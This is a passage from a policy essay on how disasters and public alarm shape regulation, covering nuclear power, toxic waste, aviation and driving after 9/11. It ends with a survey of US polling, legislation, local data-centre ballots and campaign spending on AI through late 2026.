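Kahn also tested whether disasters change how representatives vote. He picked 15 House votes that came soon after one of five disasters (Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez spill) and compared them with other environmental votes in the same year, allowing for each representative's usual position. On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills tied to disasters. Only some groups, above all liberals from the Northeast, were more likely to support them.

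This result is good evidence that disasters seldom convert opponents. It is weaker evidence on whether disasters lead to new laws, since a bill that nobody would otherwise have brought to a vote can pass with the supporters it already had. A disaster also changes how ambitious the bills are. Campaigners who would normally propose something modest may try for a moratorium, and an ambitious bill loses votes that a modest one would have kept. In addition, the votes came from an environmental group's list of key votes, which left out easy wins such as the 350 to 10 vote on inspectors.

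*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, found responses ranging from cosmetic measures that disguised inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. One of its editors, Balleisen (2014), said in a talk titled *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* that significant change is more likely if the government had already worked on a reform that opponents had blocked. This was true of most of the air crashes described earlier. He said it is also more likely if the harm is severe, there are obvious victims and villains, people think the same thing could happen to them, and several crises come in a row. The process often takes a decade or more. He listed the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 as a possible case of limited or cosmetic change.

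Nothing on this list directly measures how many lives a reform would save. Past harm is a rough guide to that, but villains and a sense of closeness are not. Jonathan Wiener, another of the book's editors, suggested in his own talk that each accident may seem more scandalous as a society becomes safer. That might explain why rare airline crashes cause more outrage than daily deaths on the road.

Even when politicians act, they may not do what the public asked for. Lodge collected more than a thousand statements from newspapers about what governments should do after food scandals in Denmark, Germany and the United States, including contaminated spinach and peanuts. In all three countries, most statements demanded tighter control from above. The governments' responses varied much more and only partly matched these demands. An angry public can apparently get a response without much say over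 its content, which leaves room for experts to improve the remedy or lobbyists to weaken it.

### Why some dangers frighten people more

The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the standard account of how people judge risk in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable or deadly they seemed. These qualities fell into two main groups, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scored high on dread if people felt they could not control it, if it could kill many at once, or if those at risk were not those who benefited. It scored high on unfamiliarity if it was new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored very high on both. Dread predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, while experts' risk ratings followed the expected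 number of deaths.

In one survey, American students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The students and League members were worried about a disaster that had not happened yet. When they estimated how many people each activity or technology killed in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure.

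Slovic also explained that a small accident can cause enormous alarm because people treat accidents as signals of what else might go wrong. A train crash that kills dozens reveals little, because everyone knows that trains sometimes crash, but a reactor accident suggests that the people in charge do not understand the reactor, even if nobody dies.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a fear can spread through a country mainly because people keep repeating it. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, so each news report makes it seem more likely. Those who know little about the danger also take other people's concern as evidence. Those who have doubts keep quiet because they do not want to seem callous or to side with a polluter. Activists, journalists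 and politicians can start this process deliberately, and legislators then face a public that seems far more certain than the evidence justifies.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a dump that contained more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Residents complained of cancers, miscarriages and birth defects, and President Carter declared an emergency in 1978. Kahn notes that the EPA has claimed that 56 per cent of the children born there between 1974 and 1978 had birth defects. Kuran and Sunstein thought the scientific evidence never justified so much alarm, but by the time anyone could check, the fear had already helped to produce the Superfund clean-up programme.

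Kuran and Sunstein acknowledged that the same process can help with a real danger that officials have neglected. How often people repeat a fear is weak evidence of whether it is correct.

### What critics say misdirected fear costs

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, described a cycle in which the public overreacts to certain risks, Congress responds with detailed instructions, and regulators try to remove the last traces of a hazard at enormous expense. People still distrust the regulators when the next scare comes, and the cycle repeats.

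Breyer illustrated this with a case from his own court about a waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was a swamp, so no children were eating soil there. It was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The dispute was over another $9.3 million of cleanup, which would have raised that to 245 days.

*Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999) found similar problems across Superfund as a whole. At most of the sites studied, the clean-up cost more than $100 million for each case of cancer it was likely to prevent. Regulators were also stricter where more residents voted, which suggests that political pressure decided some of the spending. Homeowners did not seem to value the results much. Kahn cites a study by Greenstone and Gallagher, who could not rule out that clean-ups had no effect on local house prices.

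But these critics counted mainly cancers, and Love Canal residents had also complained about birth defects. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) compared births within two kilometres of waste sites with births slightly further away, before and after each clean-up. Before the clean-up, babies born close to a site had a 20 to 25 per cent higher risk of birth defects. This difference-in-differences estimate could still reflect changes in who lived near the sites. If it is right, the public judged toxic waste more accurately than the experts who ranked it low, although some clean-ups were still absurd.

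The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more broadly in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer through trial and error, so forbidding anything that has not been proved safe also prevents people from discovering safer things. Richer people also live longer because they can afford better food, housing and medicine, so he argued that a costly rule, by making people slightly poorer, must cause some deaths. Nobody notices these deaths because they are scattered across the population.

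Economists' estimates range from about one extra death for every $7 million of cost to one for every $15 million. At those rates, the $6.4 billion of airline rules in the table above would have caused between about 400 and 900 deaths, more than the roughly 170 deaths in airline accidents between 2002 and 2009. The rules would have had to prevent several large crashes to offset the deaths they caused.

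That calculation is fragile because it depends on how much of the link between wealth and long life is caused by wealth, since illness also makes people poorer. It also depends on who pays. An extra dollar on an air ticket probably does little harm to a business traveller's health. Wildavsky infers most of the deaths from averages, and nobody could identify them individually in death records.

Tengs and Graham (1996) estimated the harm from bad priorities more directly. They examined 185 American life-saving measures and calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would save about 60,000 more lives a year. People who complain about misdirected fear often quote this number. Critics such as the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling replied that many of the expensive environmental rules on the list had never taken effect, so there was no money to redirect from them. The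 calculation also assumes that a government that cut spending on toxic waste would put the savings into something better, such as vaccines or smoke alarms, but legislatures rarely move money this way.

### Driving instead of flying

Risk displacement is harm caused when people or governments avoid one danger by turning to another. It is easier to measure when the second danger has its own records, as road accidents do.

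At the rates in the table, a 1,000-mile journey carried a risk of death of about one in 110,000 by car and one in 26 million by airliner. After the hijackings of September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) compared road deaths in the last three months of that year with the same months in the previous five years. It estimated that 353 more people had died than expected, more than the number aboard the four hijacked planes. In 2006 Gigerenzer extended the count to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

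Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving Fatalities After 9/11*, allowed for weather, road conditions and existing trends, and reached a higher estimate. They attributed 327 road deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, and as many as 2,300 in total as the effect slowly faded.

These figures seem too high to be explained by people switching from planes to cars. Americans flew about 20 billion fewer miles on domestic routes in the last quarter of 2001 than a year earlier. If they had driven all of those miles instead, at the average death rate for private cars, about 180 more people would have died. That is an upper limit, because many of the trips never took place and long journeys mostly use interstate highways, which are safer than other roads. Gigerenzer's figure for the quarter is about twice this limit, and Blalock's is more than five times the limit.

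Su and colleagues (2009) also questioned the explanation in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*. They found that road deaths rose mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, where the police also caught more people driving after drinking or taking drugs. They thought people were driving worse because of stress, and doubted the country as a whole was driving more. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) answered in *9/11, Act II* that deaths rose most in the states where driving had increased most, and that driving had increased most where there were plenty of good roads. Both could be right, and any deaths caused by stress after the attacks would have happened even if nobody had been afraid to fly.

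Frightened people do not always turn to something more dangerous. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, some people avoided trains, but López-Rousseau (2005) found no increase in driving or road deaths. Spaniards may have been more used to terrorism than Americans, and they relied less on cars.

Rules made in response to fear can also shift risk from one activity to another. Blalock and colleagues (2007) found that new checked-baggage screening reduced the number of air passengers by about 6 per cent because it made flying slower and less pleasant. They estimated that this caused about 129 road deaths in the last three months of 2002. The screening might still have been worthwhile if it prevented a bombing, but no one can observe whether it did.

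### Closing reactors

A country that closes a nuclear plant has to replace its electricity or use less, and either can kill people.

Tougher regulation after Three Mile Island led two large nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley to shut down over safety problems in 1985. Severnini (2017) found that coal plants replaced almost all of the lost electricity. Air pollution rose near the coal plants that increased their output most, and babies born in the most affected places weighed about 5 per cent less on average. Low birth weight is a sign of worse health later, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strictness caused harm that does not appear in any count of reactor incidents.

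Germany provides a larger example. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered its oldest reactors to stop, and by the summer it had closed eight of the country's 17 for good. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly records to estimate how each power plant responded to changes in demand and costs, then calculated how much each would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the nuclear power, and they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the total cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it from these deaths.

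The World Health Organization and other agencies projected in 2005 that Chernobyl would eventually cause up to about 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed to its radiation. The closed German reactors would have had to cause an accident that deadly roughly every four years to kill as many people as the coal power that replaced them. Some projections for the whole of Europe reach about 16,000 deaths, which would mean one such accident every 15 years. Neither rate is plausible for the German reactors, which had a safer design than Chernobyl's.

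The number of deaths caused by the alarm of 2011 is less certain. In 2002 Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, and in 2010, months before Fukushima, it extended the reactors' lives. It might have shortened them again even without the alarm. The estimate also assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if it had kept the reactors. If Germany built more because of the closures, they caused less pollution than the estimate implies. Even so, halving the figure would leave hundreds of deaths a year.

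In Japan the harm came through higher electricity prices. By 2012 nearly all the country's reactors had stopped, and utilities bought expensive imported fuel to replace them. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) compared regions and found that prices rose much more in those that had depended on nuclear power, by as much as 38 per cent. Households there used less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities. Those cities contain 28 per cent of Japan's population, so a similar effect nationwide would mean about 4,600 extra deaths.

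Neidell and colleagues concluded that the nuclear shutdown had killed more people than the Fukushima accident. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, but the evacuation was far more dangerous, especially for patients moved from hospitals and nursing homes. The study used a figure of 1,232 evacuation deaths, but later official counts for the prefecture are above 2,000. With the higher count, its conclusion holds only if the shutdown also caused deaths outside the 21 cities studied, which seems likely. The evacuation deaths also partly reflect risk displacement, because many of the frailest patients would have been safer staying where they were for a while.

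Another study, *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023), examined the government's campaigns to save electricity during the shortage and found the main danger in summer. Deaths rose most on very hot days in regions with ambitious savings targets, because people used less air conditioning, and the researchers estimated the toll in the thousands each year. The two studies differ on whether cold or heat was worse and whether people were responding to prices or to appeals, but both found that many people died because of the shortage.

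The Japanese result is the strongest evidence here against public alarm. The reactors could have restarted much sooner if courts, local governments and voters had not opposed it, and the people who died at home in the cold had no part in the decision to keep them closed. Some reactors would have had to close for inspection whatever the public felt, and the new regulator did make the plants safer before they restarted.

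### What death counts leave out

Slovic thought that the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts'. Someone who fears a meltdown more than coal smoke may know that smoke kills more people, but object to losing an entire town at once, leaving waste for later generations or depending on a company they do not trust. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of work that builds on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, similarly argues that technical accounts of risk leave out moral and political questions, including who is to blame for imposing a danger on others, and that people are often arguing about those questions.

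Some of these concerns could reasonably change what a government does. Airline passengers have less control over their risk than drivers do, because they have to trust a pilot, a mechanic and a regulator. People may well want to spend more to prevent a death on an airliner than a death in a private plane, and a democracy can act on that preference. The risk of a rare catastrophe is also hard to judge from past deaths. A technology that has killed few people so far may be safe, or its worst accident may not have happened yet.

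But this defence justifies extra spending better than it justifies replacing one risk with another. The Germans who breathed more coal smoke did not choose that risk, and it fell on some people much more than on others. Someone who objects to nuclear power because it endangers people without their consent has the same reason to object to the coal power that replaced it.

### Who chooses the remedy

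Breyer wanted to give more power to a small group of experienced civil servants who could compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save the most lives. This might correct the public's mistakes about risk, but it would also remove the pressure that made officials act on old recommendations after many air crashes. Accident investigation is another option, in which public alarm forces a response while expert investigators work out what went wrong.

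Waycaster and colleagues checked whether some well-known aviation safety remedies were worth their cost. In November 2001 an American Airlines Airbus crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after its pilot used the rudder so violently that the tail broke off. The investigation and the repairs to 215 similar aircraft cost roughly $52 million. Another crash of that type would have killed about 213 people on board, a loss of about $1.9 billion at the government's value of $9.1 million per life. The remedy was worth its cost if it prevented a 3 per cent chance of one more such crash during the aircraft's remaining years. For the Alaska Airlines crash of 2000, in which a badly greased screw in the tail had worn out, the break-even chance was only about 1 per cent.

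Two famous car recalls were less clearly worthwhile. The replacement of Firestone tyres in 2000, after treads separated and vehicles rolled over, cost between $1.3 billion and $1.7 billion. The benefits probably at least matched that cost, because the tyres had caused about 200 deaths. Toyota's recalls of 2009 and 2010, which followed reports of cars accelerating by themselves, cost about $1.1 billion. At most 48 deaths had been linked to the problem, and government investigators concluded that driver error may have caused many of the accidents. On these figures, the Toyota recalls probably cost more than they were worth.

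The researchers picked four cases for their prominence, and four is too few to prove that investigators choose better remedies. The aviation fixes were also cheap partly because repairing a few thousand aircraft costs far less than repairing millions of cars. Still, the findings suggest that some of the extra attention airliners receive is worthwhile, because it leads to investigations that find cheap ways to prevent very large accidents.

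*Policy Shock* recommends that governments create permanent expert bodies to investigate crises, and Balleisen names the NTSB and the Dutch Safety Board as models. Because such a body exists before the disaster, politicians cannot choose its members to get the answer they want. He also suggests checking afterwards whether anyone followed the recommendations and considering what new risks each remedy would create. However, the NTSB's advice on collision warnings went unheeded for years before the 2025 crash over Washington.

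Public fear can also lead a government to set aside expert advice. In May 2011 Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that the country's reactors were better protected against floods and power failures than those at Fukushima. Two weeks later a separate ethics commission, whose members included bishops and social scientists, recommended closing all the German reactors within a decade, and the government followed that advice.

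## Public concern about AI and what has followed from it so far

Americans became alarmed about AI without a disaster on the scale of Bhopal or Three Mile Island. The nearest precedent is the opposition to nuclear power in the early 1970s, which helped change the regulator and the cooling standards before a reactor accident had frightened the country. By December 2026, two states had passed laws on the most powerful AI models, the largest companies had made commitments at the White House, members of Congress had proposed several bills, and dozens of towns had voted against data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. It is much less clear how many of these resulted from public alarm.

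### What people fear

In 2021, 37 per cent of Americans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The share was 38 per cent in 2022 and rose to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular. It was still 52 per cent in June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026, while it fell among people aged 50 to 64.

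Most of the laws and commitments date from 2025 and 2026, when overall concern had been flat for two or three years, so the level of concern can't explain their timing. Either AI became a more prominent issue while opinion stayed the same, or something other than the public was pushing officials.

Job losses are the most widespread fear. Pew found that 71 per cent of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a university survey from early 2026, 41 per cent of workers were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Concern about AI's environmental impact has grown faster. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders,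 2026) reports that 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41 per cent a year earlier.

Public concern about losing control of AI systems is harder to measure, because pollsters usually have to describe the danger before asking about it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 84 per cent of likely voters agreed with a statement that the risk was serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addressed it. Someone who doubted the risk was serious but thought Congress should look into it would probably have agreed too.

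### How the question changes the answer

In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, support for federal oversight varied with the wording, from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of the question. The highest figure came from asking people to choose between making companies adopt safeguards against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control, and placing all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Only 8 per cent chose the second option. The lowest figure came from asking whether people supported national-security testing of the most capable models, without offering an unattractive alternative.

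The institute also found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and the institute did not mention any drawbacks in this one. But it published its full wording and all the results, so readers can check them.

The institute's figures on age conflict with Pew's from the same month. Pew found that adults under 30 were nearly as concerned as those over 65, at 55 and 59 per cent. The institute found that 41 per cent of voters under 35 were concerned, compared with 73 per cent of those 65 and over. It recruited likely voters from opt-in web panels, while Pew surveyed a panel representing all adults, which may explain some of the difference. The polls' overall figures are close (52 and 56 per cent), so the headline results don't show the disagreement about age.

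Sponsors with other aims also publish polls. Climate Power, a campaign group, commissioned an exit poll and announced that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). OpenAI paid for a survey that made data centres look like a minor issue. A sponsor can get a useful number without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and which answers to publicise.

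Pollsters without an obvious stake still find that most people want more regulation. Annenberg found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent thought it had done too much. But in another Pew survey, described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67 per cent did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent did not trust companies.

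Comparing polls over time can also mislead. Annenberg found in early 2026 that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, and exit polls in November found 76 per cent opposed. But 30 per cent of Annenberg's respondents were neutral, and 70 per cent of the rest were opposed, so opposition may have grown by much less than 27 percentage points.

### How much AI matters to voters

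Estimates of how many voters cared about AI in the November 2026 midterm elections range from 1 per cent to more than half. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects most of the figures below. The October NBC figure comes from *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026). The figure from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

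| Pollster | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Data centres influenced their vote at all | 33% |
| AP | AI data centres were "crucial" | about 25% |
| TrueDot | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
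| NBC, October | AI data centres were the country's most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |

The two TrueDot figures at the top and in the middle come from an experiment. TrueDot split its sample at random and asked the first half how much data centres had influenced them. It asked the second half whether data centres had influenced them at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Giving people an easy chance to say no lowered the figure by at least 24 percentage points. OpenAI paid for the survey, but the comparison is trustworthy because the split was random.

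The NBC figure also looks smaller beside the others in the same poll. Voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and 90 per cent named government corruption, 89 per cent the cost of living, 74 per cent the war in Iran and 73 per cent immigration enforcement.

Most people therefore seem to have an opinion about AI, but few seem to vote on it. Reason fairly replies that hardly anyone would have named data centres as the top issue in 2024, so even 3 per cent is a large increase.

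### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophes. The AI Policy Institute's polls found that most Californians supported the bill, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found more opponents than supporters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it regulated models by their size, regardless of how they were used.

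Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53. It makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Companies that break it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect in January 2026.

National concern about AI barely changed between the veto and the signature, with Pew's figure at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. The bill changed much more, since SB 53 does not require outside audits or a shutdown provision. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended making companies more transparent. Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers, endorsed SB 53. Public concern may explain why the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, could try again so soon, but the academics' advice and the weaker text better explain why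 he succeeded.

New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

These two laws only partly contradict the political version of fatalism. Both states adopted rules that powerful companies had resisted, but only after their governors got the rules weakened.

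### Parents and chatbots

Specific events made people afraid for children's safety, and families spoke about them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. About a week later OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls. In September the parents testified to a Senate committee, and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affected children. In October California passed a law that requires such chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who talk about suicide.

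Of the AI cases, this one most resembles the Colgan families' campaign for stricter pilot standards and is the best evidence against the individual version of fatalism. A few bereaved parents clearly affected what companies and legislators did. But the threat of damages from a lawsuit would have given OpenAI a reason to act even if the public had not been worried, and the wide publicity gave it another reason.

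### The attempt to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This provision received little public attention at the time, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known it was there. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

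The opposition was less united than that vote suggests. Supporters had spent days negotiating a shorter ban with exceptions for children's safety, and when the deal collapsed, even its main backers voted to remove the provision. Opponents also had their own reasons to object. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wanted to keep their states' power to make laws, while musicians and children's groups wanted to keep particular protections. Public alarm made it easier for them to win, but organised opponents did most of the visible campaigning.

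In December 2025, after Congress had again declined to bar states from regulating AI, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply with California's. The order went against what most people seem to want. The AI Policy Institute later found that only 16 per cent of voters, and 20 per cent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI.

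### Local votes on data centres

Voters had their most direct say in local ballots on 3 November 2026. Lundry counted 47 measures about data centres in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, typically with about 77 per cent of the vote. Other trackers counted 40 wins in 41 measures. The only loss in both counts was in Harwood, North Dakota, where the measure did not mention data centres. It would only have required a review and a hearing before the town approved large industrial projects.

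In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, the council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February. Residents gathered enough signatures to put the decision on the ballot, and about 80 per cent of voters chose to overturn it. By the time of the vote, the developer's deal had reportedly already failed.

Political fatalism is plainly wrong about these towns, but they are not a representative sample of the country. Many of the 47 measures were put to a vote because opponents were already well organised, and almost half were in Ohio. Together, the measures drew only about 260,000 votes.

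It is also doubtful how much of this was alarm about AI. In TrueDot's survey, 23 per cent of voters were worried mainly about higher electricity bills and 15 per cent about harm from AI itself. Voters were also more likely to say that their vote had been affected by politicians not listening (28 per cent) than by the data centres themselves. Some of the opposition does seem to be about AI, though. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57 per cent of voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent preferred a ban when the alternative included safety rules and help for workers.

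Banning a data centre does not require anyone to test a model or fix its faults, and the company may build elsewhere. If enough places banned data centres, though, AI companies might have to slow down. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in US capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026).

### Did AI decide any seats?

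Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that they also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after campaigning hard against data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after running advertisements that called his opponent the face of data centres in the state.

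Analysts disagree about how much AI and data centres affected the 2026 elections. Reason's Christian Britschgi, who supports data centres, thinks voters punished Trump's party because Trump was almost the only national politician who still praised data centres. Hashim, who edits a publication on AI policy, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Lundry says the elections were about the cost of living, and that data centres were the one cause of higher bills that people could vote against. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but that most people who voted Republican also opposed them.

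Britschgi himself reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, which is awkward for his account. He suggests that their Republican opponents had also turned against data centres, leaving the candidates nothing to argue about. Democrats in difficult seats may also have been more willing to try the message. Neither explanation does much to support the idea that campaigning on data centres won seats.

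The campaign results are more informative than the polls. Public First, which wants stronger AI safeguards, is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on an election if they don't coordinate with the candidate. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists four Democrats Public First supported, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. The Republicans should have done better if voters had been choosing candidates for their views on AI safety, so party seems to have mattered far more.

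Politicians may respond to public alarm before it has decided any election. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic campaigns, pointed out that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. He hadn't seen their private polling, so his view of why they shifted is only an interpretation. But a governor who changes position because he fears losing has responded to public opinion, even if he misjudged how much voters cared.

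### The money on both sides

The industry's main network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It started with about $100 million, and its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First has received much of its money from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to an affiliated group, according to Gage.

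Gage counts $44.4 million spent on candidates by groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry's power, and $27.9 million by the industry's side. Part of the fight was among AI companies and their investors, who paid for campaigns that suited their views of regulation. Anthropic would have to follow any strict rules itself, and its leaders warned about AI's dangers long before it had rivals, although a critic could say that such rules would burden its rivals more.

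*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, so Leading the Future could say it had punished a legislator for regulating AI, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

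In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage lists. Two groups hostile to the industry together targeted ten candidates, all of whom lost. Gage warns against reading too much into this, because most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

The results may still change what members of Congress fear. Mancur Olson's theory implies that an organised industry should beat scattered citizens partly because legislators fear its money. The AI industry spent money on the 2026 elections, but this spending mostly failed in close races. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

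### Bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, which Transformer described that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democrat Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
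- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, gives the midterm vote as a reason to legislate before 2028. Her stated reason is useful evidence, but she had introduced the first version of her bill with a Republican before the election, so the vote can't have caused that version. It may have changed the next one. The morning after the election, Hashim expected Congress to want a bill with tougher standards and narrower limits on state laws than the FRONTIER Act had. None of the three proposals in December would override stronger state laws.

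Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a strong bill in the first months of 2027. Democrats would probably need a few Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump would have to sign it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is more cautious and expects the mixture of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, in the autumn of 2028.

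### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the election, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, making voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

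The approaching election may be one reason for the accord, and an administration that had tried to stop states from regulating AI had something to gain by looking careful. But people inside AI companies had been pressing for action too. In July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to Axios.

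These warnings and the public's alarm are hard to separate because each adds to the other. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, said that executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. An employee's warning may reach an official directly, or it may alarm voters, who then pressure the official.

The accord's content looks more like the insiders' work than the public's. It sets minimum standards for internal controls, which few voters are likely to have asked for. The accord is also voluntary, whereas when the AI Policy Institute asked whether the government should review the most capable models, 65 per cent of respondents wanted compulsory review and 22 per cent wanted voluntary review. The chemical industry's code also relied on voluntary commitments at first, and the companies that joined it did not cut their pollution any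 faster than others.

Security officials can also get companies to act without a public campaign. In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, after the companies told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Most people had never heard of these weaknesses. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. Anthropic had also restricted access in April, when it limited Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws, to a vetted group of defenders.

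### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's second inquiry has more force than the accord because companies have to answer a subpoena. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency had begun investigating that summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

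The subject of the subpoenas suggests that incidents at the companies prompted the inquiry more than polls did. Publicity about those incidents could have made the agency more eager to act, as publicity may have done with chatbots and children in 2025, but there is no direct evidence of that. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models. If the inquiry does change those designs, it will be one of the few cases so far in which a federal agency has altered the technology itself.

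### Has AI become safer?

Of the American measures described here, only California's laws and the local restrictions on data centres were binding by early December 2026. New York's law was a few weeks from taking effect, the accord was a promise, and the three federal proposals had not become law. Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures improved a safety outcome, or even a precursor such as the number of serious safeguard failures.

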